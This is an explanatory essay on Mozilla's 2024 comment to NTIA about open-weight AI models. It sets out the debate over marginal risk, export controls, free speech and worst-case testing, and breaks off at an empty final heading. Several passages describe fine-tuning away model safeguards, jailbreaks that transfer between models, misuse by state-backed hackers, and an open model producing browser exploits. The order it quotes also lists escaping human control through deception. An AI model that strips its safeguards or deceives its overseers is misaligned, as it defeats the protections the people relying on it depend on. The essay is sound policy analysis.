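# Mozilla's 2024 comment to the US government on open AI models

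## The government's question and how Mozilla came to answer it

On 27 March 2024 Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox web browser, filed a comment with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that advises the president on communications policy. NTIA had asked what, if anything, the government should do about powerful AI models that anyone can download. Mozilla answered that openness makes AI safer, more accountable and more competitive, and that policy should be based on the risk open models add over closed ones. The filing is easy to confuse with two texts that Mozilla had organised with others: a public statement of October 2023 and a letter to the Secretary of Commerce dated 25 March 2024.

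### What changes when the weights are public

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The output depends on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own website or programming interface.

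In its report after the consultation, NTIA explained that when a developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can adapt the model. Users can compress it, merge it with another model, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data (for instance, text in a language the developer neglected). All of this takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained in, and whoever does this can share the altered version.

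People can also run the model on their own machines, which a hospital or a bank might want because its data stays in-house. But then nobody else can see how they use it, and the developer can't cut off a user who abuses the model or take the weights back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

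Some of these differences are matters of degree. People also bypass closed models' safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the programming interface. NTIA judged that open-weight models still have significantly fewer safeguards overall. The irreversibility of releasing weights probably matters most for policy, since the developer of a closed model can correct a mistake after release.

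An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, even if other parts of it stay private. "Open source AI" is a stricter label, and it had no settled meaning when Mozilla filed its comment. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, was still working out one for AI, as its *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* shows. By Mozilla's account, the eventual definition also requires the source code and information about the training data, but not the full datasets. Mozilla used the term more loosely. In comments to another US agency that September, Mozilla (2024) described models "loosely grouped" as open source, which typically have public weights, are free to download and come with fairly permissive licences. Most of these would count as open-weight, but not all would count as open source. Developers can also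 choose a level of access between open and closed, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing a model in stages.

Throughout the dispute, the "marginal risk" of an open model means the risk it adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible.

### The consultation

The question came from Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. In section 4.6, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report back on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available (Federal Register, 2023). He cited substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, "such as the removal of ...".

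The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has several parts. The developer must have trained the model on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, a count that for practical purposes is the number of weights, and it must be usable in a wide range of settings. Finally, it must perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Biden gave three examples:

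- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- escaping human control through deception.

The words about easy modification matter a great deal for open weights, because they extend the definition to models that are harmless when released but that cheap fine-tuning would make dangerous. This is presumably also why a model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards. The minimum size excludes small models, however capable they become, though NTIA invited comment on those too.

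NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and gave the public 30 days, until 27 March. It put nine questions, most of them with several parts. In brief:

1. What should "open" and "widely available" mean? Are weights widely available once 10,000 organisations hold them, or a million? How long after a closed model does an open one of similar ability appear?
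2. How do the risks of public weights compare with those of closed models, and with those of other software and sources of information?
3. What do public weights offer for competition, research, safety, fairness and national security?
4. Do the risks or benefits change if other components become public too?
5. Which tests can reveal the risks and benefits of a release, and can anyone regain control of weights that are already out?
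6. What can policymakers learn from open source software, and how do licences affect competition and risk?
7. Which voluntary, domestic or international measures would help? Should hosting sites such as Hugging Face carry models that fail safety standards?
8. How can anyone make rules that will last? Is the amount of computation used in training (the order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government) a useful measure of risk?
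9. What else should the agency consider?

NTIA's request for comment was fairly favorable to defenders of openness. Its background section devoted three paragraphs to the benefits of open models and one to the risks. NTIA asked how public weights could improve safety, which presupposes that they can, and in its sixth question it invited a comparison with open source software, the subject on which Mozilla has the longest record. But NTIA also raised the possibility of restriction, asking what measures could "reliably prevent" wide access to a model's weights.

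NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments (the Open Source Initiative gives 362). Like Mozilla, Meta, Microsoft, civil liberties groups and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security all recommended some version of looking at marginal risk, and NTIA concluded that commenters generally agreed on the approach. They could agree on it because people who accept marginal risk as the right measure can still disagree completely about how large it is.

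### Mozilla and its interests

The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that dates from 2003, owns the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company that makes Firefox. Mozilla is therefore both a charity and a technology business. Its support for open source predates the current wave of AI, since Firefox is itself an open source project. Mark Surman, the foundation's president, credits Firefox with opening up the browser market. In *AI Insight Forum*, a written statement to the US Senate, Surman (2023) suggested that the market might never have seen real competition without it.

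By the time of the filing, Mozilla also had a financial stake in open AI. *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023) announced a start-up that would build an independent "open-source AI ecosystem", with an initial investment of $30 million. In the Senate statement, Surman cited a $200 million commitment to trustworthy AI that Mozilla had joined with nine other foundations. Mozilla's venture fund backs more than 45 young companies, according to *Building a balanced portfolio*, and lists trustworthy AI among its three priorities. Mozilla also wants to lead an alliance around open source AI, and *A Vision for AI and Data* proposes it for that role. Surman (2026) continued to call for collaboration around open source in *Mozilla President*, urging Canada, the EU and other "middle powers" to form a coalition against the dominance of a few AI companies.

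Mozilla was an interested party, since a rule against publishing weights would probably have cut off much of the raw material its AI plans depended on. But it had argued for open software for some twenty years before it invested in AI, so the investments are unlikely to have produced the opinion. Some of what Surman told the senators also did not fit a simple campaign for openness. He wanted binding rules, with no exemption for open source developers. He warned that some companies use talk of openness "as a facade" for their own interests. He was also sceptical of regulating only the products built on AI models, because some faults, such as bias, enter when the developer trains the model.

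### From the Joint Statement to the filing

Mozilla's first big intervention came at the end of October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November. Governments met there with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) gives the chair's summary of what they agreed on testing. Mozilla was worried that some people were using the fear of existential risk to push for measures that would shut down open source AI, as it explained a week later in *A Third Way on AI* (2023).

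Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is a few hundred words long. It concedes that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities", because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. The signatories replied that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The first reply is a step towards the marginal-risk argument, but it doesn't compare the size of the risks, and one technology can carry far more risk than another. The signatories supported the second reply by appealing to experience, but they named no case.

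They then called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only path to safety "naive at best, dangerous at worst." The word "only" makes that idea easy to reject, since someone who wanted to keep a handful of the most dangerous models closed and publish the rest could have agreed with the criticism.

The signatories asked for investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", with three aims. They wanted independent researchers to speed up understanding of what AI can do and what harm it causes. They wanted more public scrutiny and accountability, with regulators adopting tools to monitor large systems. And they wanted lower barriers for newcomers who build AI responsibly. Only the third aim seems to depend much on anyone being able to download a model's weights. Vetted access for researchers and regulators could achieve much of the other two.

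The statement drew a wide range of signatories. They included Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whose companies publish model weights, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who are better known as critics of the industry. The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and serving ministers from France and Taiwan also signed. More than 1,500 people had signed within about a week, and the total reached 1,821. But the signatories said they held different views on "how open source AI should be managed and released". NTIA went on to ask more or less that question, so the statement is good evidence of broad support for openness as a value but not for any particular rule about weights.

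On 29 February 2024, three days after NTIA opened its consultation, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought over 40 people together for the Columbia Convening. According to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024), the participants considered openness across the whole AI stack, from data and hardware to the user interface, whereas the public debate had mostly been about models. They called comparing marginal risks "one promising approach" and wanted more people to write to NTIA. They disagreed about release. Some favoured releasing models in stages, some cared more about other parts of the stack, and some wanted every part to be as open as possible.

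The meeting brought together what Mozilla called "the openness community". The guest list fits that description, with people from Meta, IBM and Hugging Face and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. About a quarter of those listed held a post or fellowship at Mozilla. Short technical and policy summaries were ready in time for the filing, but the full paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), appeared only in May.

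The joint letter followed on 25 March. Mozilla drafted it with the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, and addressed it to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo under the title *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). It carries the names of 23 organisations and 24 academics, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Fair Housing Alliance to the free-market R Street Institute. (One of the academics, Joelle Pineau, signed for McGill University; five months earlier she had signed Mozilla's statement for Meta.)

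This text was more careful than the October one. The signatories wrote that "we do not claim that openness is always beneficial" and accepted that it may sometimes make risks worse. They asked that policy sustain the benefits of open models, rest on "clear evidence of marginal risks", and meet well-defined risks with tailored measures. To illustrate marginal risk, they argued that anyone who fears that open models help disinformation campaigns should compare them with what a propagandist can already do using a closed image generator or Photoshop. They particularly feared export controls, which another part of the Commerce Department was discussing, and argued that broad controls might be impractical and violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

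The demand for clear evidence puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This matters because the evidence may arrive only after a dangerous model is already public, a difficulty NTIA acknowledged in its report that July. The letter is also in some tension with what Surman had told the Senate. Mozilla's (2024) announcement of the letter summed up part of it as a call for policy to focus "more on AI applications, not models". Surman had been talking about liability and had objected to regulating applications alone, so the two positions are compatible, but the emphasis had clearly changed.

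Mozilla filed its own comment two days later, on the last day of the consultation. CDT (2024) filed a separate one the same day. Mozilla was now writing only for itself, so it no longer needed wording that 46 other signatories could accept. It also had space to go through the parts of the AI stack and respond to the security arguments for keeping models closed.

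## What Mozilla's filing argued

In the filing, Mozilla connected points that the joint letter had mostly listed. In outline, its argument runs:

1. An AI system has many parts besides the weights, and its developer can open each of them to a different degree. A rule about weights alone therefore misses much of what matters.
2. Openness helps more companies compete, speeds up research and lets outsiders check AI systems.
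3. Only the risk that openness adds can justify restricting it, and dangers that nobody can yet describe are a poor reason to restrict anything.
4. Export controls would sacrifice these benefits and probably fail to protect national security anyway.
5. The government should therefore fund research and support open development, and avoid rash rules whose damage it couldn't repair.

The quotations from the filing on competition, marginal risk and free speech come from the endnotes to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and those on hasty rules come from Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (2024). The arguments about the AI stack, open science, safety research and export controls are taken from Mozilla's restatements of them in its 27 March summary and in its comments later that year to the National Institute of Standards and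 Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls.

### Openness across the AI stack

Mozilla's summary began with the AI stack, which includes the weights, data, code, hardware and documentation, as well as the product people use. Basdevant, François and colleagues developed the idea in full in their May 2024 paper, which grew out of the Columbia Convening. They describe how openness varies across the components of the model and the larger system around it, and ask what people want openness for. The purpose matters because a scientist who wants to reproduce a result needs the data and code, while a bank that wants to keep its records in-house mainly needs the weights.

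Developers can also open each component to different degrees. In its September comments to NIST, Mozilla (2024) asked the agency to define these "gradients of access" and set out the risks of each. They range from no outside access, to use through a chat window or programming interface, to a file that anyone can download.

Mozilla raised two practical problems with rules that treat a model as a single object. First, people increasingly run several small models together, so Mozilla asked NIST whether four models of four billion parameters each, working in tandem, would count as one dual-use foundation model. Second, one group publishes an open model, another fine-tunes it, and someone else builds a product on the result, and the original developer usually doesn't know what the others are doing. Mozilla concluded that no single set of duties could fit all of these groups.

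Mozilla was commenting on NIST's draft guidance on misuse, which had seven objectives. Mozilla called three of them "fundamentally misaligned" with open source AI: preventing theft of the model, managing misuse risk before deployment, and responding to misuse afterwards. This is accurate, since nobody can steal a file that is free to download, and a developer can't monitor a model on someone else's computer. But it's not obviously an argument for openness, because a security official could read the same three objectives as a list of protections a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

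An audit shows more clearly what the other parts of the stack add. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes and hires an outside auditor to examine two candidates. Model A has public weights, but its developer keeps the training data secret. Model B's developer has published the weights, data and code.

| What the auditor wants to know | Model A (weights only) | Model B (weights, data and code) |
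|---|---|---|
| Does it write worse summaries for some groups of patients? | Can test this as often as necessary, on the hospital's own machines | Can run the same tests, then look for the cause in the data |
| Does it recite private text from its training? | Can catch it producing what looks like a real record, but can't confirm the origin | Can search the data for the passage and measure how much the model has memorised |
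| Are its scores on medical exams genuine? | Can only guess whether it saw the questions in training | Can search the data for the questions |
| Did the developer filter the data as it said? | Has to take the developer's word | Can inspect the code and the resulting data |
| Did this data really produce these weights? | Can't check | Can repeat the training, if anyone will pay for it |

Even Model A is easier to audit than a closed model, because Model A's developer can't cut off the auditor's access or change the model halfway through the tests. But the auditor can mostly see only what Model A does, not why it does it.

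EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published both its GPT-Neo models and the Pile, a large dataset. In a comment that NTIA quoted, EleutherAI said Carlini and colleagues had written that their study of harmful memorisation "would not have been possible" without the release of both. According to the Open Source Initiative's round-up of the comments, MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, argued that people need open data and code as well as weights to understand fully what a safety benchmark is measuring. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training of the largest models, since GPT-4 cost OpenAI around $100 million to train.

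Mozilla was right that a debate about weights alone leaves out much of what makes a model accountable. But auditors only need to see the training data, and a contract could give them access without anyone publishing it. Some parts of the stack are also more dangerous than others. Biden's order presumably concentrated on weights because anyone who has them can run the model, whereas training data is little use to a criminal who can't afford to train on it. A rule that covered only weights could therefore still address the main source of risk.

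### Competition and open science

Mozilla argued that open models help competition by reducing the cost of switching suppliers. A business or public body that builds its product on one company's programming interface has to rebuild that product to change supplier, so it tends to stay even if the price rises. NTIA added that customers who build on an open model keep the weights permanently and can move them between cloud providers.

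Mozilla also warned of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same system and one flaw hurts people everywhere. It thought concentrating advanced research in ever fewer laboratories might make this worse and entrench existing methods at the expense of new ones. Open weights help only if people build different things with them, since thousands of products fine-tuned from one popular open model could all inherit the same flaw.

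Citing the researchers Widder, West and Whittaker, Mozilla conceded that openness alone won't make the market competitive. It added that big companies may co-opt openness, and that many have profited from open source software without reinvesting in the communities that wrote it. Its claim was therefore fairly modest, that open models help competition alongside other measures.

Mozilla's examples of open science included the transformer and low-rank adaptation, as Mozilla (2024) recalled in its October comments to BIS. Google openly described the transformer, the design underlying all leading language models, in a 2017 paper. Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them, stored as the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, matrices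 eight numbers wide would need only about 65,500 new ones. The October comments add Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which volunteers are building a multilingual speech dataset that includes communities often underrepresented in training data.

The transformer is an idea in a paper, low-rank adaptation is a technique with free code, and Common Voice is data, so none of them is a set of model weights. They illustrate Mozilla's point about the stack well, but a government could ban publication of the most powerful models' weights without restricting any of them. Low-rank adaptation comes closest to supporting the case for open weights, because outsiders can't use it unless they have weights to adapt or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. CDT gave NTIA a more direct example, in which researchers used the public weights of Mistral 7B to cut the computing power needed to fine-tune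 it by a factor of ten.

### Outside scrutiny

Mozilla argued that openness also makes AI safer, because independent researchers can find faults the developer missed and regulators can check systems for themselves. Its evidence came partly from red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to the October comments, researchers had used open models to find ways past the safeguards of AI systems, including leading closed ones, whose makers could then fix the weaknesses. NTIA mentions one method, discovered on Meta's Llama 2, that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

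This is a benefit of open weights, but the makers of closed models benefit most, because OpenAI can fix its model for every user at once, while people who have downloaded an old version of Llama can keep using it with the flaw. Attackers can also learn what works from the published method.

In its own comment to NTIA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency distinguished harms that the people running a model don't want, such as a security hole in a power company's system, from harms they intend. Scrutiny helps with the first kind because the power company will want to install the fix, whereas someone using a model to commit a crime won't. The agency still thought that responsibly developed open models would probably be less prone to harm and misuse overall than models the public can't audit.

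### Marginal risk and unknown dangers

Mozilla wrote on page 13 of the filing, "Debates around safety and 'open source' AI should center marginal risk." In its comments to NIST, Mozilla asked the agency to apply the same standard to misuse.

In the same comments, Mozilla suggested that NIST define misuse as violating a model's licence or terms of service, which fits badly with a focus on marginal risk. A licence that is open source in the strict sense puts no restrictions on use, so under Mozilla's definition it would be almost impossible to misuse a fully open model, whatever harm somebody did with it. Marginal risk is a better test because it is based on harm rather than licence terms.

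Mozilla also announced that the filing would take on claims about "unknown unknown" security risks, or dangers nobody has thought of yet. Part of its answer was probably the remark on page 11 that there is also "so much unknown about the benefits of AI", which policymakers must not ignore. On that reasoning, unknown risks can't justify a restriction by themselves, because there are unknown benefits too.

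I think a defender of closed models would reply that this overlooks timing. A developer who withholds the weights this year loses a year of benefits but can still publish them next year, when people know more, whereas a developer who publishes them now can't take them back. Mozilla also warned in the filing that rash decisions "may cause irreparable damage" to the open source AI ecosystem. Volunteers might well leave and start-ups close. But a government can repeal a bad rule and people can start new projects, so this damage seems less permanent than the release of weights. That is a reason to give unknown dangers somewhat more consideration than Mozilla did.

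### Export controls and free speech

In October 2024, Mozilla commented on a proposed BIS rule that would require companies to report their plans for training advanced models and building large computing clusters. The rule didn't propose export controls on open models, but Mozilla raised the subject, referring back to its NTIA filing and the joint letter. Export controls forbid people to send certain goods or technology abroad without a licence. Mozilla called them a "blunt instrument" that could obstruct innovation, research, competition and transparency, and still fail to protect national security because they would be hard to enforce in practice.

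A control on exporting weights would be blunt because a file on a public website is available in every country. It would amount to a ban on publishing the weights, even for Americans. Foreign developers could also publish their own models. RAND, a research organisation, advised NTIA to consider which foreign actors could re-create equally capable models before it tried to control open ones.

Mozilla used an example to show BIS how hard it is to say who must obey a rule. An American programmer contributes to a large open source project in their spare time, and the project later grows past the threshold for reporting to the government. The programmer has no control over the project's plans and may not know who started it or where that person lives. Mozilla asked what the programmer's obligations would be.

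These are good objections to broad controls, but they have less force against a narrow order that stops one known company from publishing one model after tests have found it dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a middle position in its comment to NTIA. It didn't want export controls on AI models yet, but it thought the biological risks were grave enough that the government should have controls ready.

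Mozilla added a constitutional argument in a footnote. US courts have held that computer source code is expression protected by the First Amendment, and Mozilla suggested that "a similar argument could be made" for sharing information about weights. The caution was sensible, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way programmers read and learn from source code, and the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued a week later that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. NTIA expected restrictions based on what a model can do, such as evading human control, to face fewer legal challenges than restrictions based on what it expresses.

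### What Mozilla wanted from the government

In the filing, Mozilla asked for "a careful balancing of benefits and risks" and for governments to promote and fund research. In August 2024 Mozilla reiterated its support for measures such as:

- helping the open source AI community to develop norms for releasing models responsibly;
- investing in the development and upkeep of open source AI;
- giving the agencies responsible for civil rights, competition and science a part in making policy on openness.

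Mozilla also appealed to national interest. Its March summary described openness as central to US leadership in technology and warned that ill-conceived rules could threaten that leadership. Mozilla also told BIS that open models would make the government less dependent on a few suppliers.

All the August measures would support open development, and the research might show how large the marginal risk is. But they don't specify how much marginal risk would be too much.

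### Are open models a public good?

The passages that NTIA and Mozilla quoted from Mozilla's filing don't use the term "public good", though people often defend open source by calling it one. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Response to NTIA Dual Use RFC* (2024), for example, describes open source software as "a global public good". Mozilla uses a different phrase in its mission statement, which calls the internet a "global public resource" that should be open and accessible to all.

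The two phrases mean different things. In economics, a public good is something that is hard to exclude people from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. The internet doesn't strictly qualify, since providers cut off customers who don't pay and heavy traffic slows everyone down. Mozilla uses its phrase to express a view about who should have access.

Published weights fit the economic definition of a public good well. Copying the file takes nothing from anyone who already has it, and once enough people have copies, the developer can't stop others from getting one. Some licences forbid certain uses, but NTIA noted that they can be hard to enforce. A closed model's weights are just as easy to copy, but the developer can exclude everyone, so weights become a public good when the developer publishes them. Running the model, however, takes computing hardware, which only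 so many people can use at once and which its owners can refuse to share. A small company may be able to get a very large model's weights for free but not afford to run it.

Economists expect markets to produce too few public goods, because whoever pays for one can't charge everybody who benefits. This is quite strong support for Mozilla's call for public funding, but much weaker support for the claim that the government should never restrict publication. Economists use "good" in a technical sense that includes things people can use for harm, and a developer who releases a public good can't keep criminals from using it along with poor students and small start-ups.

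## Whether open release makes AI safer or more dangerous

Mozilla told NTIA that outside scrutiny makes AI safer. Several other organisations argued in the same consultation that scrutiny isn't enough for the most capable models, because a developer who publishes the weights can no longer stop misuse. Few of them opposed open models in general, and most worried about models more capable than any that existed in March 2024.

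### The case for keeping the most capable weights closed

OpenAI (2024) gave the most concrete example. Together with Microsoft, it had recently caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI pointed out that it could do this only because it hosted the models. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

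Mozilla usually replies that people abuse proprietary technology too, and the hackers in OpenAI's example were using closed models. But the example also shows that the developer of a closed model can respond to abuse. OpenAI didn't say how much the hackers had gained from its models or what they did afterwards, and the hackers could presumably have switched to an open model. Mozilla also questioned the motives of companies that cite misuse, seeing "a clear agenda to stifle competition". That accusation doesn't fit OpenAI very well. The company makes its money from closed access, but it told NTIA that the best American AI ecosystem would include open releases, and it published the weights of a capable language model in 2025.

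Withers (2024) set out the national security risks of open models in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that hostile states could make a downloaded model more dangerous by training it on data the public doesn't have, such as records of how hackers develop their attacks. Open weights also undercut US controls on chip exports, because a Chinese laboratory that lacks the chips to train a model can download one. Mozilla replied that controls on weights would be hard to enforce and would probably fail. That reply has held up, because Chinese companies now publish the most capable open-weight models and an American ban wouldn't apply to them. But it doesn't answer Withers's other point, that nobody can recall the weights if a dangerous ability is discovered later.

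The biosecurity argument depends more on forecasts. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security conceded in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* that early studies had found no statistically significant help from AI models in planning biological attacks, but it thought this a poor guide to later models. In one of the studies, by OpenAI, experts with access to GPT-4 were more accurate on all five measures than experts without it, though none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI cited the study to NTIA as evidence of no significant marginal risk, while the centre saw the beginning of a trend. The study was small and would probably have missed a modest effect, so it can't settle which of them was right.

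The centre also described Evo, an open model that designs DNA and proteins. As a precaution, Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Less than a month after release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses cause no known disease and are useful in gene therapy, so the episode was harmless, but it shows how quickly outsiders can add data that a developer deliberately left out. Evo was also too small to count as a dual-use foundation model under Biden's order.

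Mozilla responded to forecasts like these by arguing that unknown benefits deserve as much weight as unknown risks. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, took an intermediate position. It endorsed Mozilla's joint letter and the marginal-risk test, but advised developers of frontier models (those well beyond the current state of the art) to begin with restricted access and consider open release only once they had confidence in their safeguards. This advice is compatible with Mozilla's request that NIST define degrees of access, so the two organisations disagreed less about principle than about the default for new models.

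The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, thought current models were probably safe to publish because they weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But it wanted developers to release the weights of future models only if they could be confident of the consequences. This would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas Mozilla's joint letter put it on those who wanted to restrict release.

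### Measuring marginal risk

Mozilla and its allies relied heavily on a paper that appeared the day after NTIA opened its consultation. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for working out how much risk an open model adds. They applied the steps to sexual images that people make of others without their consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals or online groups alter pictures of celebrities or of people they know.
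2. **Establish the existing risk.** People were already doing this with Photoshop, and users of one automated service on Telegram had made over 100,000 images of women.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** Social media companies can take the images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals between them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Open image models make the abuse much easier for people without technical skill, whereas the developer of a closed model can block it. There were already several real cases with clear victims.
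5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** The models run on an ordinary laptop, so withdrawing them isn't feasible. It is still possible to act against versions that people have tailored for abuse, and against the images themselves.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Abusers may move to small or encrypted platforms, where removal is harder.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here. But they judged the added risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. That conclusion assumed that defenders would keep their advantage as models improved.

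They also examined one earlier study on each of seven kinds of misuse: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Only one of the seven studies covered every step. When Mozilla announced the joint letter, it said this research emphasised the "limited evidence" that open models create new risks. That is accurate, but the evidence was limited largely because few people had made the right comparison, rather than because they had made it and found no new risks.

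The lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford, but others came from Meta, Hugging Face, CDT, the Open Source Initiative and Mozilla's own start-up, Mozilla.ai, so the group was hardly neutral. Their finding on sexual images is more credible because it went against the interests of several of their employers. They also acknowledged that the method can't be used to weigh risks against benefits and doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

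The estimated added risk from an open model depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an attacker succeeds 3% of the time using only a search engine, 10% using a closed model with weak safeguards, and 12% using a new open model. The open model then adds 9 percentage points over the search engine but only 2 over the closed model.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Chance of success without the new open model | Chance with it | Marginal risk |
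|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models are easy to misuse | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Closed models are well guarded | 3% | 12% | 9 points |
| Closed models are well guarded, but an equally capable open model is already public | 12% | 12% | 0 points |

The open model is the same in every row, but its marginal risk rises from 2 points to 9 because closed models have become safer. A finding of low marginal risk can therefore go out of date even if the open model doesn't change. Once the new model is released, the attacker succeeds 12% of the time in every row, so better safeguards on closed models don't protect anyone from this attacker as long as an equally useful open model is available.

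The last row shows a different weakness. A developer who publishes second adds no points, however dangerous the model is. If five developers in turn each published a model that added 2 points, the attacker's chances would double from 10% to 20%, even though each release looked minor. The points also don't measure the size of the harm, and 2 points matter far more for a pandemic than for a scam.

### Harm on record

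Sexual imagery is still the clearest case of harm from open weights, and the evidence on other kinds of misuse is thinner. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report, mentions that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details. NTIA judged at the time that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than public sources on the internet.

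The shortage of documented cases is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. OpenAI could report on state-backed hackers because it could see what they were doing with its models. If the same hackers run an open model on their own machines, usually no outsider can see what they do and report it.

### Open source software as a guide

Mozilla told NIST that AI models share many properties with "classical" software, since people often download them and run them locally, so the government should learn from decades of managing misuse in open source. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which expected publicly auditable models to be less prone to harm, also drew lessons from open source. Its *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source* reported a general consensus among security specialists that publishing tools useful to both attackers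 and defenders does more good than harm, partly because attackers will often get hold of them anyway.

The comparison is weaker for repairs. If someone finds a security hole in Firefox, a programmer can change the faulty lines, test the result and send out an update, which protects everyone who installs it. If someone finds that a model gives dangerous advice, the fault is harder to fix. As Withers explained, people can't read weights as they read code, so isolating a particular fault is impractical. The developer can train the model further, but this may not remove the fault. Even if it does, the old weights stay in circulation and people can still use them.

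The software comparison is therefore a reasonable guide when a hospital wants its model to be safe, but a poor one when someone wants to misuse a model. Even the hospital may not get the full benefit. CISA warned that users who have the weights but not the training data have little ability to find or fix vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), the agency's later guidance recommends treating such a model as proprietary software of incomplete provenance. Most open-weight models would fall into that category.

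Recent work on Mozilla's own browser has also complicated the software side of the analogy. Because Firefox is open source, the code for a security fix can become public before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group Epoch AI's work on the subject, includes a report from 29 October 2026 in which researchers gave such fixes to the Chinese model GLM 5.3. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same models to find security holes and can shorten the wait for updates. But the low risk rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024 assumed that defenders would keep their advantage, and that assumption now looks much weaker.

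### Testing an open model at its worst

Developers of open models had mostly tested the version they were about to release. Such tests reveal little about what an attacker could turn the model into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the worst case for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI was preparing to publish. They acted as an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model further to remove its safeguards, which can be done with little loss of ability, and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

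In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test, and every model scored zero in simulated computer networks unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that the model didn't reach the company's "High" risk level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known threats.

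This test was much more demanding than checking whether a model refuses bad requests, and it's good evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little danger in August 2025. For biology, though, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, because they reasoned that attackers can get past the normal version's safeguards. That corresponds to the first row of the table above. If o3's safeguards actually work, the real baseline was lower and the release added more risk than the comparison suggests. On the other hand, they didn't give rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated the risk the release added.

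They also warned that assessing marginal risk isn't enough on its own, because open models could become dangerous through a series of releases that each add only a little risk.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

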